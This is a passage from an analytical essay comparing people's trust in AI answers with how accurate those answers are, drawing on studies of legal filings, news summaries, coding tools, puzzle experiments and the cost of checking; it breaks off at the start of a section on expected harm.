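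Researchers have tried to estimate how many court filings are drafted with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an analysis of complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI-assisted drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. But the estimates depend heavily on the method. With different settings, a single detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints. The researchers' own estimate is more credible because they calibrated it against filings known to contain AI errors and filings from before ChatGPT. However, a complaint drafted with AI may not contain any citations supplied by AI.

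The count of cases is incomplete too. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge noticed but didn't mention.

This also makes the recent decline hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models. People may also be checking more carefully, or making subtler mistakes that courts don't catch instead of citing invented cases. Demir cites research in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, so newer models have not always invented fewer.

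Even a reliable rate would not measure trust. Suppose 1% of AI-assisted filings reach the court with a false citation. This could happen if 5% of AI drafts contained one and users missed a fifth of them, or if 1% of drafts contained one and users missed them all. Users in the second case would be far less careful. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to examine drafts before anyone had checked them. Law firms and legal software companies could do this with their own records.

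### News answers and trust in AI summaries

The largest test of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%.

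The headline figure of 45% therefore includes failures other than factual errors. An answer could state every fact correctly and still fail because it credited a claim to the wrong broadcaster. The 20% figure is closer to the measure needed to compare trust with accuracy, though it leaves out minor errors. The answers date from 2025, and all four companies have updated their products since.

In audience research the BBC published at the same time, just over a third of UK adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, rising to almost half of those under 35. Like the Which? figures on legal and money questions, these can't be compared directly with test results, because they measure the share of people who trust AI rather than the share of answers people expect to be accurate. They therefore don't show that the public is too sceptical, even though most answers in the test had no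 major accuracy problem. Someone could correctly estimate that four in five answers are free of major errors and still not trust them, because one bad answer in five is too many for a news service.

Researchers could fill the gap cheaply by asking ordinary news readers how likely the EBU's graded answers are to be accurate. They would need to separate accuracy from sourcing, since readers can't easily judge whether an answer fairly represents a broadcaster's reporting.

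### Developers who use tools they distrust

Software developers report little trust in AI but use it heavily. In Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. Only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, and 46% distrusted it.

This can be perfectly reasonable. A developer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, and reading a draft is often quicker than writing one. It depends on the developer actually checking, though. In a survey that Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, published in January 2026, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. At least 48% must therefore have sometimes added unchecked code although they didn't fully trust it. (If 52% don't always check, and at most 4% trust the code fully, at least 48% do neither.)

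A trust survey alone would suggest that these developers don't rely too much on AI. The checking figures suggest otherwise, but they don't measure how many errors got through, and some unchecked changes, such as a one-line edit to a button's colour, carry little risk.

Veracode, which sells security testing, tested code from more than 100 models and reported in 2025 that it had security flaws in 45% of cases. The company chose tasks in which well-known flaws could easily occur, so the rate in everyday code may be much lower. The surveyed developers did not rate this code, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a trust-accuracy gap.

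METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' beliefs with measurements of the same work, though it measured speed rather than accuracy. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

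METR's February 2026 update suggested that AI was speeding developers up. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made AI look less helpful than it was. The original trial, which found a 19% slowdown, is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but it still shows how wrong experienced people can be about the effect of AI on their own work.

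Overestimating how much time an AI tool saves doesn't imply overestimating how often it is correct. Developers in the 2025 trial thought the tool was saving them time, but they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

### The claim that 66% of employees don't check

A survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne produced one of the most quoted figures on unchecked AI output at work. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) says in one place that 66% of employees *rely* on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and in another that 66% *trust* it without checking. The first wording describes behaviour and the second an attitude, and the developer surveys show how widely the two can differ.

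With either wording, 66% is a share of employees, not of outputs. Without a frequency, it groups people who never check anything with people who once used an unchecked meeting summary. It also doesn't show how many of the unchecked outputs were wrong. Ryser and colleagues also write that more than half of the employees reported mistakes at work because they had relied too much on AI. This is better evidence of harm, but people can report only the mistakes they know about.

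Ryser and colleagues also surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and the replies show why stated trust is hard to compare with accuracy. One participant wrote that they trusted the information 100% if it was fine for it to be wrong, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". The chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on how much the user needs it to be, so at least one of those percentages must describe something other than perceived accuracy.

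## Can people tell which tasks an AI system will get wrong?

People often ask a chatbot about things they have never asked it before, so they have to guess how well it will do from how it did on other questions. This kind of guess works fairly well with people, since someone who can solve calculus problems can nearly always add fractions. AI systems follow such patterns much less reliably. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that appeared similar.

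Even a user whose trust is highly specific, in Lee and See's sense, can therefore trust a system most on the wrong tasks.

### Predicting one answer from another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the *human generalisation function*. It takes a question that a model has answered, along with whether the answer was right, and returns a person's belief that the model will get another question right.

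In an online survey, participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, which came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic. The survey didn't name the model.

Most randomly chosen pairs did not change anyone's estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and used it to choose most of the later questions. They collected 18,972 responses. BERT could predict from the text whether people would revise their estimates with an AUC of 0.81, which suggests that people revise them fairly consistently. It predicted an average chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

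A smaller experiment, using chemistry questions and logic puzzles, found that participants' predictions were better calibrated for other people than for language models. In MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, Rambachan explains that "these language models don’t actually show patterns of expertise like people would". The evidence is thin, because the human answers came from only 15 people. Participants also knew that the answers came from either people or AI, but not which, so they couldn't apply a different rule to AI.

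### How a more capable model can do more harm

The study's main claim is that a more capable model can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people rely on it for tasks it gets wrong. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, with some invented numbers added, a user has 50 questions on arithmetic, 30 on single-variable calculus and 20 on multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable.

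The user sees system A fail at calculus and gives it only the arithmetic. The user then sees system B solve a multivariable calculus problem, assumes it can also do easier calculus, and gives it all the problems. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point.

| | Right | Wrong | Total if an error costs 0.5 | Total if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, arithmetic only | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
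| Model B, all questions | 70 | 30 | 55 | −200 |
| Model B, avoiding its weak subject | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

B correctly answers every question that A does, and 20 more, but the user is far better off with A when the penalty for errors is large. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, an answer is worth using only when its chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 90% when $c = 9$. The user gave B the single-variable questions because they wrongly believed that B's accuracy on them exceeded that threshold.

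Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by scoring how well people's beliefs, as estimated by BERT, matched the right and wrong answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers had equal weight, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a small early model, scored lowest (0.466). GPT-4 still scored highest at a threshold of 90%. At 99%, which gives wrong answers 99 times the weight of right ones, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca scored highest (0.392).

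This result is weaker than it sounds. At a threshold of 99%, the score almost entirely measures people's average doubt about the model's answers to questions it gets wrong. On those questions, they would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4 and 61% confident in Alpaca. That difference of roughly one point is estimated from 500 pairs. Because the score is averaged over wrong answers, it also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 gave fewer of them. The data suggest that people could foresee GPT-4's errors no better than those of a much weaker model, but they don't show that GPT-4 would have done more harm overall.

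### Judging AI by what people find difficult

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose a more specific rule: people assume that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, and its accuracy was unrelated to how difficult people found them.

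Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. If its accuracy was 82% throughout, they overestimated it by about 8 points on the easiest problems and underestimated it by about 17 on the hardest. These errors would nearly cancel out in their average estimate, which was 80%.

This doesn't contradict the hard-easy effect, which concerns questions that are hard for the system. These problems were hard for people.

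Participants also interpreted ChatGPT's results as they would a student's. A success raised their confidence more when the problem was hard for people. If the share of adults who got a problem wrong was 80 percentage points higher, the increase in confidence was about 13 points larger. A failure lowered their confidence more when the problem was easy. This is sensible for a student, because someone who fails an easy problem will probably fail harder ones, but the difficulty of the problems ChatGPT got right or wrong did not help predict how it would do on others.

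The same habit can make people give up on a useful system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually helpful. Some were understandable mistakes, like explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were equally useless but stranger, like recommending baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

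### Predicting what AI will choose

People also misjudge AI on decisions with no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 Americans made nine choices about tokens worth small sums of money. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot, GPT-4o, would choose on average on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close.

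| Decision | People's choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. A second group of 300 predicted other people's choices far more accurately, though they projected their own tastes to a similar degree.

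None of these choices is right or wrong, so the results don't belong on a map of trust against accuracy. They matter for delegation, because a cautious person might let an AI agent invest their money, assuming it is cautious too. GPT-4o had to choose immediately in the experiment, without reasoning or knowing anything about the user, so an assistant with more information might match its user better.

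### Easy for people, hard for current models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old, but today's best models still fail at some things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four near-identical versions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, answering 97.8% correctly on a single try. Its chance of answering all four versions correctly four times in a row was 92.4%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%.

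Across 19 kinds of task, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models. The correlation probably doesn't hold for tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that seemed easy for people and that at least one model got wrong.

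People do far better than AI systems on some tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Neither study asked people how well they expected the models to do, so neither measured overtrust. People who have heard that chatbots miscount things may already be wary. But if people judge current models as they judged ChatGPT in 2023, they will expect the fewest errors on exactly these tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people also overestimate the efficiency benefits of AI on simple tasks.

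### Why experience may not correct these beliefs

Regular use doesn't seem to be enough to teach people which tasks an AI system will get wrong. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People may also excuse failures. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users of AI agents were charitable towards them even when tasks failed, perhaps because of the novelty.

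Even someone who notices every failure may learn little from each one about where the model will fail next. Kelly and colleagues found that when a model failed one version of a question, it was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. A user who sees a model miscount the mugs in one photo can't tell whether it will miscount them in the next.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants good conditions for learning when to rely on an AI. Participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI, and saw after each whether their pick had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

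When the AI had a name, "Morgan", and a human-like logo, 34% of participants still chose it for both kinds of task at the end. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did so, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. These figures come from 117 people. In a larger, earlier sample, participants also overused the black box less, but they didn't choose the best policy more often.

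The 34% is less damning than it looks, because using the AI for everything lowered participants' scores by only about 1.2 right answers over the next 20 problems. The difference was also hard to spot. If someone split the 30 easy problems evenly between people and the AI, the AI would do at least as well about 30% of the time by chance. Chance doesn't easily explain the difference between the Morgan and black-box groups, however, because both faced the same odds.

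Outside the laboratory, users often get no feedback on whether an answer was right. Suppose a system gets 30 of 100 programming tasks and 30 of 100 document summaries wrong. The user discovers 27 of the programming errors, because the code doesn't run, but only 3 of the summary errors, because nobody rereads the documents. A user who counts only known errors will estimate the system's accuracy at 73% for programming and 97% for summaries. The true figure is 70% for both, so the gap between estimated and actual accuracy is 3 points for programming and 27 for summaries, which is the share of answers with errors the user never discovered.

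People who avoid using an AI system for a task don't get feedback on how well it does that task. Someone who never gives an AI hard maths problems because it once failed an easy one won't find out that it can solve them.

### Training a second model to predict the errors

Software might be able to predict a system's errors even if people can't. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) pairs each language model with an *assessor*, a second model that learns from a record of which questions the first got right. The assessor estimates the chance that the language model will answer a new question correctly before the language model sees the question. A product could then refuse the riskiest questions or send them to a person.

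PredictaBoard scores a language model together with an assessor, which predicts whether the model will answer each question correctly. If it scored only the assessor, an assessor paired with a model that always failed could get a perfect score by predicting failure every time. The main score is the largest share of questions the pair can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit.

Suppose at most 5% of accepted answers may be wrong. System A answers 66 of 100 questions correctly, but its assessor is no better than guessing at which answers are right. About a third of whatever it accepts will be wrong, so it can't safely accept anything, and A and its assessor score zero. System B answers only 50 questions correctly, but its assessor accepts 50 answers, of which 48 are right. The error rate is 4%, so B and its assessor score 50%, although A is the more accurate system.

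The first results were modest. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried 12 simple assessors on each of 41 language models, using a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Most assessors did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUC of around 0.7. The share of questions that a model and its assessor could accept fell sharply when the allowed error rate dropped from 20% to 10%, and the assessors did worse on a benchmark they hadn't trained on. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), most of the models tested did better than chance at predicting which coding tasks they themselves would solve.

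Better assessors may well be possible, because errors don't seem to be spread randomly across questions. Kelly and colleagues found 122 families of questions on which at least two models failed. In 83 of them, a single version accounted for at least half of the failures. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Something about the wording or the picture evidently makes those versions hard, and an assessor could learn to recognise it even if people can't.

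### Which cells to test first

A company that can't test every cell of its map should start with questions that look easy to people but are hard for its system, because users probably expect far fewer errors on those questions than the system makes.

| | Easy for the system | Hard for the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks easy to people** | Little gap likely | Overtrust likely, so test first |
| **Looks hard to people** | Undertrust likely | Gap uncertain, since users expect some errors |

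To find these cells, the company can show users a few dozen questions of each kind without the answers, ask how likely the system is to get each one right, and subtract the system's accuracy in a small pilot from their estimates. The result is only a rough guide to the trust-accuracy gap, because people may change their minds when they read an answer. If the results for two cells are about equal, the company should start with the one where users are less likely to discover errors, such as summaries of documents that nobody rereads.

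The pilot should also include several versions of each question. When the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed on any of a question's four versions, they failed on only one of them 61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. In those cases, a pilot that tried only one version would miss the problem about three times in four.

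## Why do people accept wrong answers?

Once an answer is on the screen, users can check it for mistakes instead of guessing how well the system will do. They still accept many errors, for two main reasons.

People accept wrong answers partly because of how the answers are presented. An explanation or a chatty tone can make an answer more believable without making it more accurate, as length and stated certainty did in the Irvine experiments. Users may also misjudge their own knowledge. Someone who would normally say "I don't know" may feel sure after reading a fluent reply and see no need to check it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which instant, fluent AI answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially in novices.

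### Explanations for people who can't solve the problem

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested how explanations affect users who can't easily verify an answer. The 125 participants were high school graduates. Each saw eight problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four of the answers were right. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

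The researchers split participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw some form of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument that it is right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
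| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. They also told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against the answer. These figures don't really support the researchers' conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference.

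People accepted more errors only when given the argument that the answer was right, and the increase was 4 points. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so two groups would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and no two groups differed by that much.

The signed gap, which is the percentage of answers people accepted minus the percentage that were right, would be misleading here. People who saw only the answers accepted 57% of them when 50% were right, a gap of +7 points. When people saw the full reasoning, the gap was about +15 points, even though they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They looked more overtrusting mainly because they accepted more correct answers.

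Participants' opinions of the explanations give better evidence of false trust. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Confusing reasoning was a useful warning, because most of the answers that came with it were wrong, but reasoning that seemed clear was a much weaker sign that the answer was right.

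### False health advice in a conversational tone

A conversational tone contains no evidence for or against an answer, though an explanation can. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment on tone by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

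Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The researchers argue that this happens because a conversational style weakens the common assumption that machines lack human intuition. The result fits the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which a warm tone made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

Because all participants received false information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at spotting errors or more trusting of everything.

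Liao and Sundar also tested a tool that let users check whether evidence supported the chatbot's claims. Some participants had to click a button to check before they could continue, some could choose whether to click it, some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and some had no tool. Trust fell only among participants who clicked the button. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked it.

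It is hard to say how much of that fall the tool caused, because people who chose to click may already have been more doubtful. Everyone given the compulsory button clicked it, so the fairest test would compare that whole group with the people who had no tool. McVerry doesn't report that comparison or the size of the effects. We would also expect people to trust a claim less after learning that no evidence supported it. For a real product, the harder problem is probably the half who don't click.

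### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always decline to answer.

Some participants had no AI, while others could get advice from a language model called Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so the model would probably make something up. Its advice was nearly always wrong. In four of the experiments, participants decided for each question whether to ask for advice. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically.

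In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask for advice declined only 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Automatic advice had a similar effect.

Accuracy also fell. Across the three experiments that measured it, people who weren't paid for accuracy got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. One experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Without payment for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

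In the same three experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged for "I don't know". In the experiment with 843 people, they repeated this rule beside every question. The results are below (wrong answers are the remainder after the other two rows).

| | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
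|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

When participants were not paid, AI advice raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points were questions where people would otherwise have said "I don't know", and the other 17 were questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

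Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined slightly more often and got more answers right. But they still did much worse than people without AI. Under the payment rule, the figures in the table imply an average loss over the six questions of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

Under this rule, giving an answer makes sense only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5. If that is roughly the probability they had in mind, answering made sense given what they believed, and their mistake was in judging how likely the answer was to be right.

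Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" responses can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool wasn't reliable. But participants had little way of knowing that. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right on the others. Someone used to getting good answers about films from chatbots would have had some reason to expect them here.

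The design therefore shows how wrong advice affects people, but not how often AI advice is wrong or whether people are unreasonable to accept it. If the advice had been right 90% of the time, the same fall in "I don't know" responses would mostly have meant more right answers. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether these responses fall as much when the advice is usually correct.

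These findings do not show why participants accepted wrong answers. They may have trusted the AI, having an answer at hand may have made them more willing to guess, or the fluent wording may have suppressed doubts they would otherwise have noticed. Asking participants to rate the advice separately from their own answer would help distinguish these explanations.

### "Cognitive surrender" on short puzzles

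Few people can check the colour of a cartoon turtle from memory. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that people can check by thinking, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

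Their three experiments and a small online repeat involved 1,372 people, who each solved seven puzzles. Participants with AI access could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Access to AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had been assigned more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

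Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", such as using a calculator as part of one's own reasoning. Of the cases across the experiments in which people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer, they classify 73% as surrender.

Like an error acceptance rate, that figure overstates the AI's influence. The AI gave the wrong answer that people tend to give on their own, and people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A matching answer also doesn't show how much someone thought about it. The fall in accuracy from 46% without AI to 32% with it is better evidence of the harm.

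In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious of AI. But they still solved only 46% of the puzzles when the AI was set to be wrong, compared with 64% on a puzzle they did without AI.

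Payment and feedback together had a much larger effect here than payment alone did on the film questions. The feedback may explain this, since it showed people that the AI was making mistakes. The puzzles are also easier to check, because people can work out that the ball doesn't cost 10 cents if they try harder. Trying harder doesn't help them answer a film question about a car they never noticed.

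In the first experiment, participants were more likely to follow wrong advice if they scored lower on a short intelligence test or trusted AI more. However, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, they rated their trust only after the task.

### Overestimating a score achieved with AI

If AI makes people overconfident about their answers, they should also overestimate how well they do on a whole test. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes a study of this by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues. The researchers gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to use ChatGPT at least once for each problem.

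People who took a 20-problem test with AI scored about three points higher than people who had taken it without AI in the past. But they believed they had solved about 17 problems when they had solved about 13, an overestimate of about 20 percentage points.

Without AI, the weakest performers on such tests usually overestimate themselves the most. With ChatGPT, strong and weak performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts. Both patterns reappeared in a second experiment with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI. People still overestimated their scores in that experiment, even though everyone could earn a bonus for estimating correctly.

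People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Yazan and colleagues found that people who said they understood terms such as "hallucination" did better when a chatbot was wrong. The two studies measured different things, so these findings can both be true. A person can catch more errors than average and still overestimate how many they caught.

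It is less clear that AI changed how these people judged their own knowledge. Most of them pasted the problems into ChatGPT and accepted its answers with little challenge. An estimate of 17 out of 20 may therefore mainly reflect how accurate they thought ChatGPT was, which would make the result ordinary overtrust. Researchers could separate the two by asking participants how many of ChatGPT's answers they thought were right and how many problems they could have solved alone.

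Other evidence suggests that people aren't overconfident in every kind of self-assessment. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. All five groups did better than they had predicted, by an average of 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant. The differences between the groups may be due to chance. These people were predicting a future score, while participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues were judging work they had just done with ChatGPT.

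### When skipping the check is reasonable

A rival explanation is that people accept wrong answers because checking isn't worth the trouble. Film trivia doesn't matter much, and a user who verified every answer would lose most of the time the AI saved. Warren and colleagues found in interviews and a survey of 1,000 people that whether users check chatbot replies depends on the circumstances, and that users are concerned about the effort of verifying sources.

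Shaw and Nave agree that surrender isn't inherently irrational, and their own results support this. If people behave as they did in the first experiment, and the AI is right on a share $a$ of the puzzles, then access to it raises their accuracy when

$$71a + 32(1 - a) > 46$$

which is true when $a$ is above about 36%. The AI in the experiment was right about half the time, so participants probably scored about 5 points higher on average than they would have without it, despite all the errors they accepted.

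For a single answer, checking is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

$$q \times d \times L > C$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ is the loss from acting on the error, and $C$ is the cost of the check.

The earlier example of tax allowances shows how overtrust affects this decision. Users thought that 12% of the answers about allowances were wrong, but 30% were. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and always reveals any error. If the user values their time at $30 an hour, each check costs $10.

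| Loss from an error | Expected loss if 12% are wrong | Expected loss if 30% are wrong | What overtrust changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.40 | $6 | Nothing, since checking isn't worth $10 either way |
| $50 | $6 | $15 | The user skips a check that is worth making |
| $200 | $24 | $60 | Nothing, since checking is worthwhile either way |

For the $20 error, skipping the check is reasonable, and knowing the system's true error rate wouldn't change the decision. For the $50 error, skipping the check is reasonable given what the user believes, but that belief is wrong, and each skipped check costs them $5 on average. The gap between trust and accuracy changes the decision only when the break-even error rate, $C/(dL)$, lies between the error rate users expect and the true one.

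Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how many errors the check catches. If it caught only half of them, checking for a $50 error would save $7.50 on average and cost $10, so even someone who knew the true error rate would do better to skip it. People who can't judge the answer themselves are often in this position, as most of the high school graduates were with the engineering problems.

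The time needed to check answers only partly explains the results of the film study. Correcting a wrong answer was worth 20 cents, or one minute of searching for someone who values their time at $12 an hour, so it was reasonable not to look the answers up. But saying "I don't know" took no time and would have avoided the expected loss, so the time needed to check can't explain why paid participants so rarely said it.

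Another test is time pressure, which makes checking harder. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those who consulted the AI followed its wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% without a time limit.

The effort of checking answers also doesn't explain why people became more confident. Someone who accepts an answer just to save time can still admit that it may well be wrong. In the puzzle and film experiments, people with AI were much surer of their answers, which suggests that many of them believed the AI.

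In everyday life, some people may have good reasons not to check AI answers, even if participants in these experiments did not. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw calling the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. The researchers set how often the AI was wrong, and most of the errors had little or no consequence for participants.

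The argument works poorly for Aarons, the lawyer who filed the brief with invented witnesses. Suppose his time is worth $300 an hour and he could have checked each statement against the trial record in five minutes, at a cost of $25. With a $5,000 fine for an error, skipping a check would have made sense only if fewer than 1 in 200 statements were false. The threshold should be even lower, because the fine doesn't include the possible harm to his client, who was appealing a life sentence.

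## How can a map decide which safeguards come first?

Checking a single answer is worthwhile when the loss the check is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. A company can do a similar calculation for each cell of its map. The cell with the largest gap between trust and accuracy won't always come first, because the gap measures only how far users misjudge a kind of answer. The calculation also depends on how many people ask for such answers, how many of the wrong ones they act on, and how much harm follows.

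### Expected harm in each cell

The expected harm in a cell over a month is

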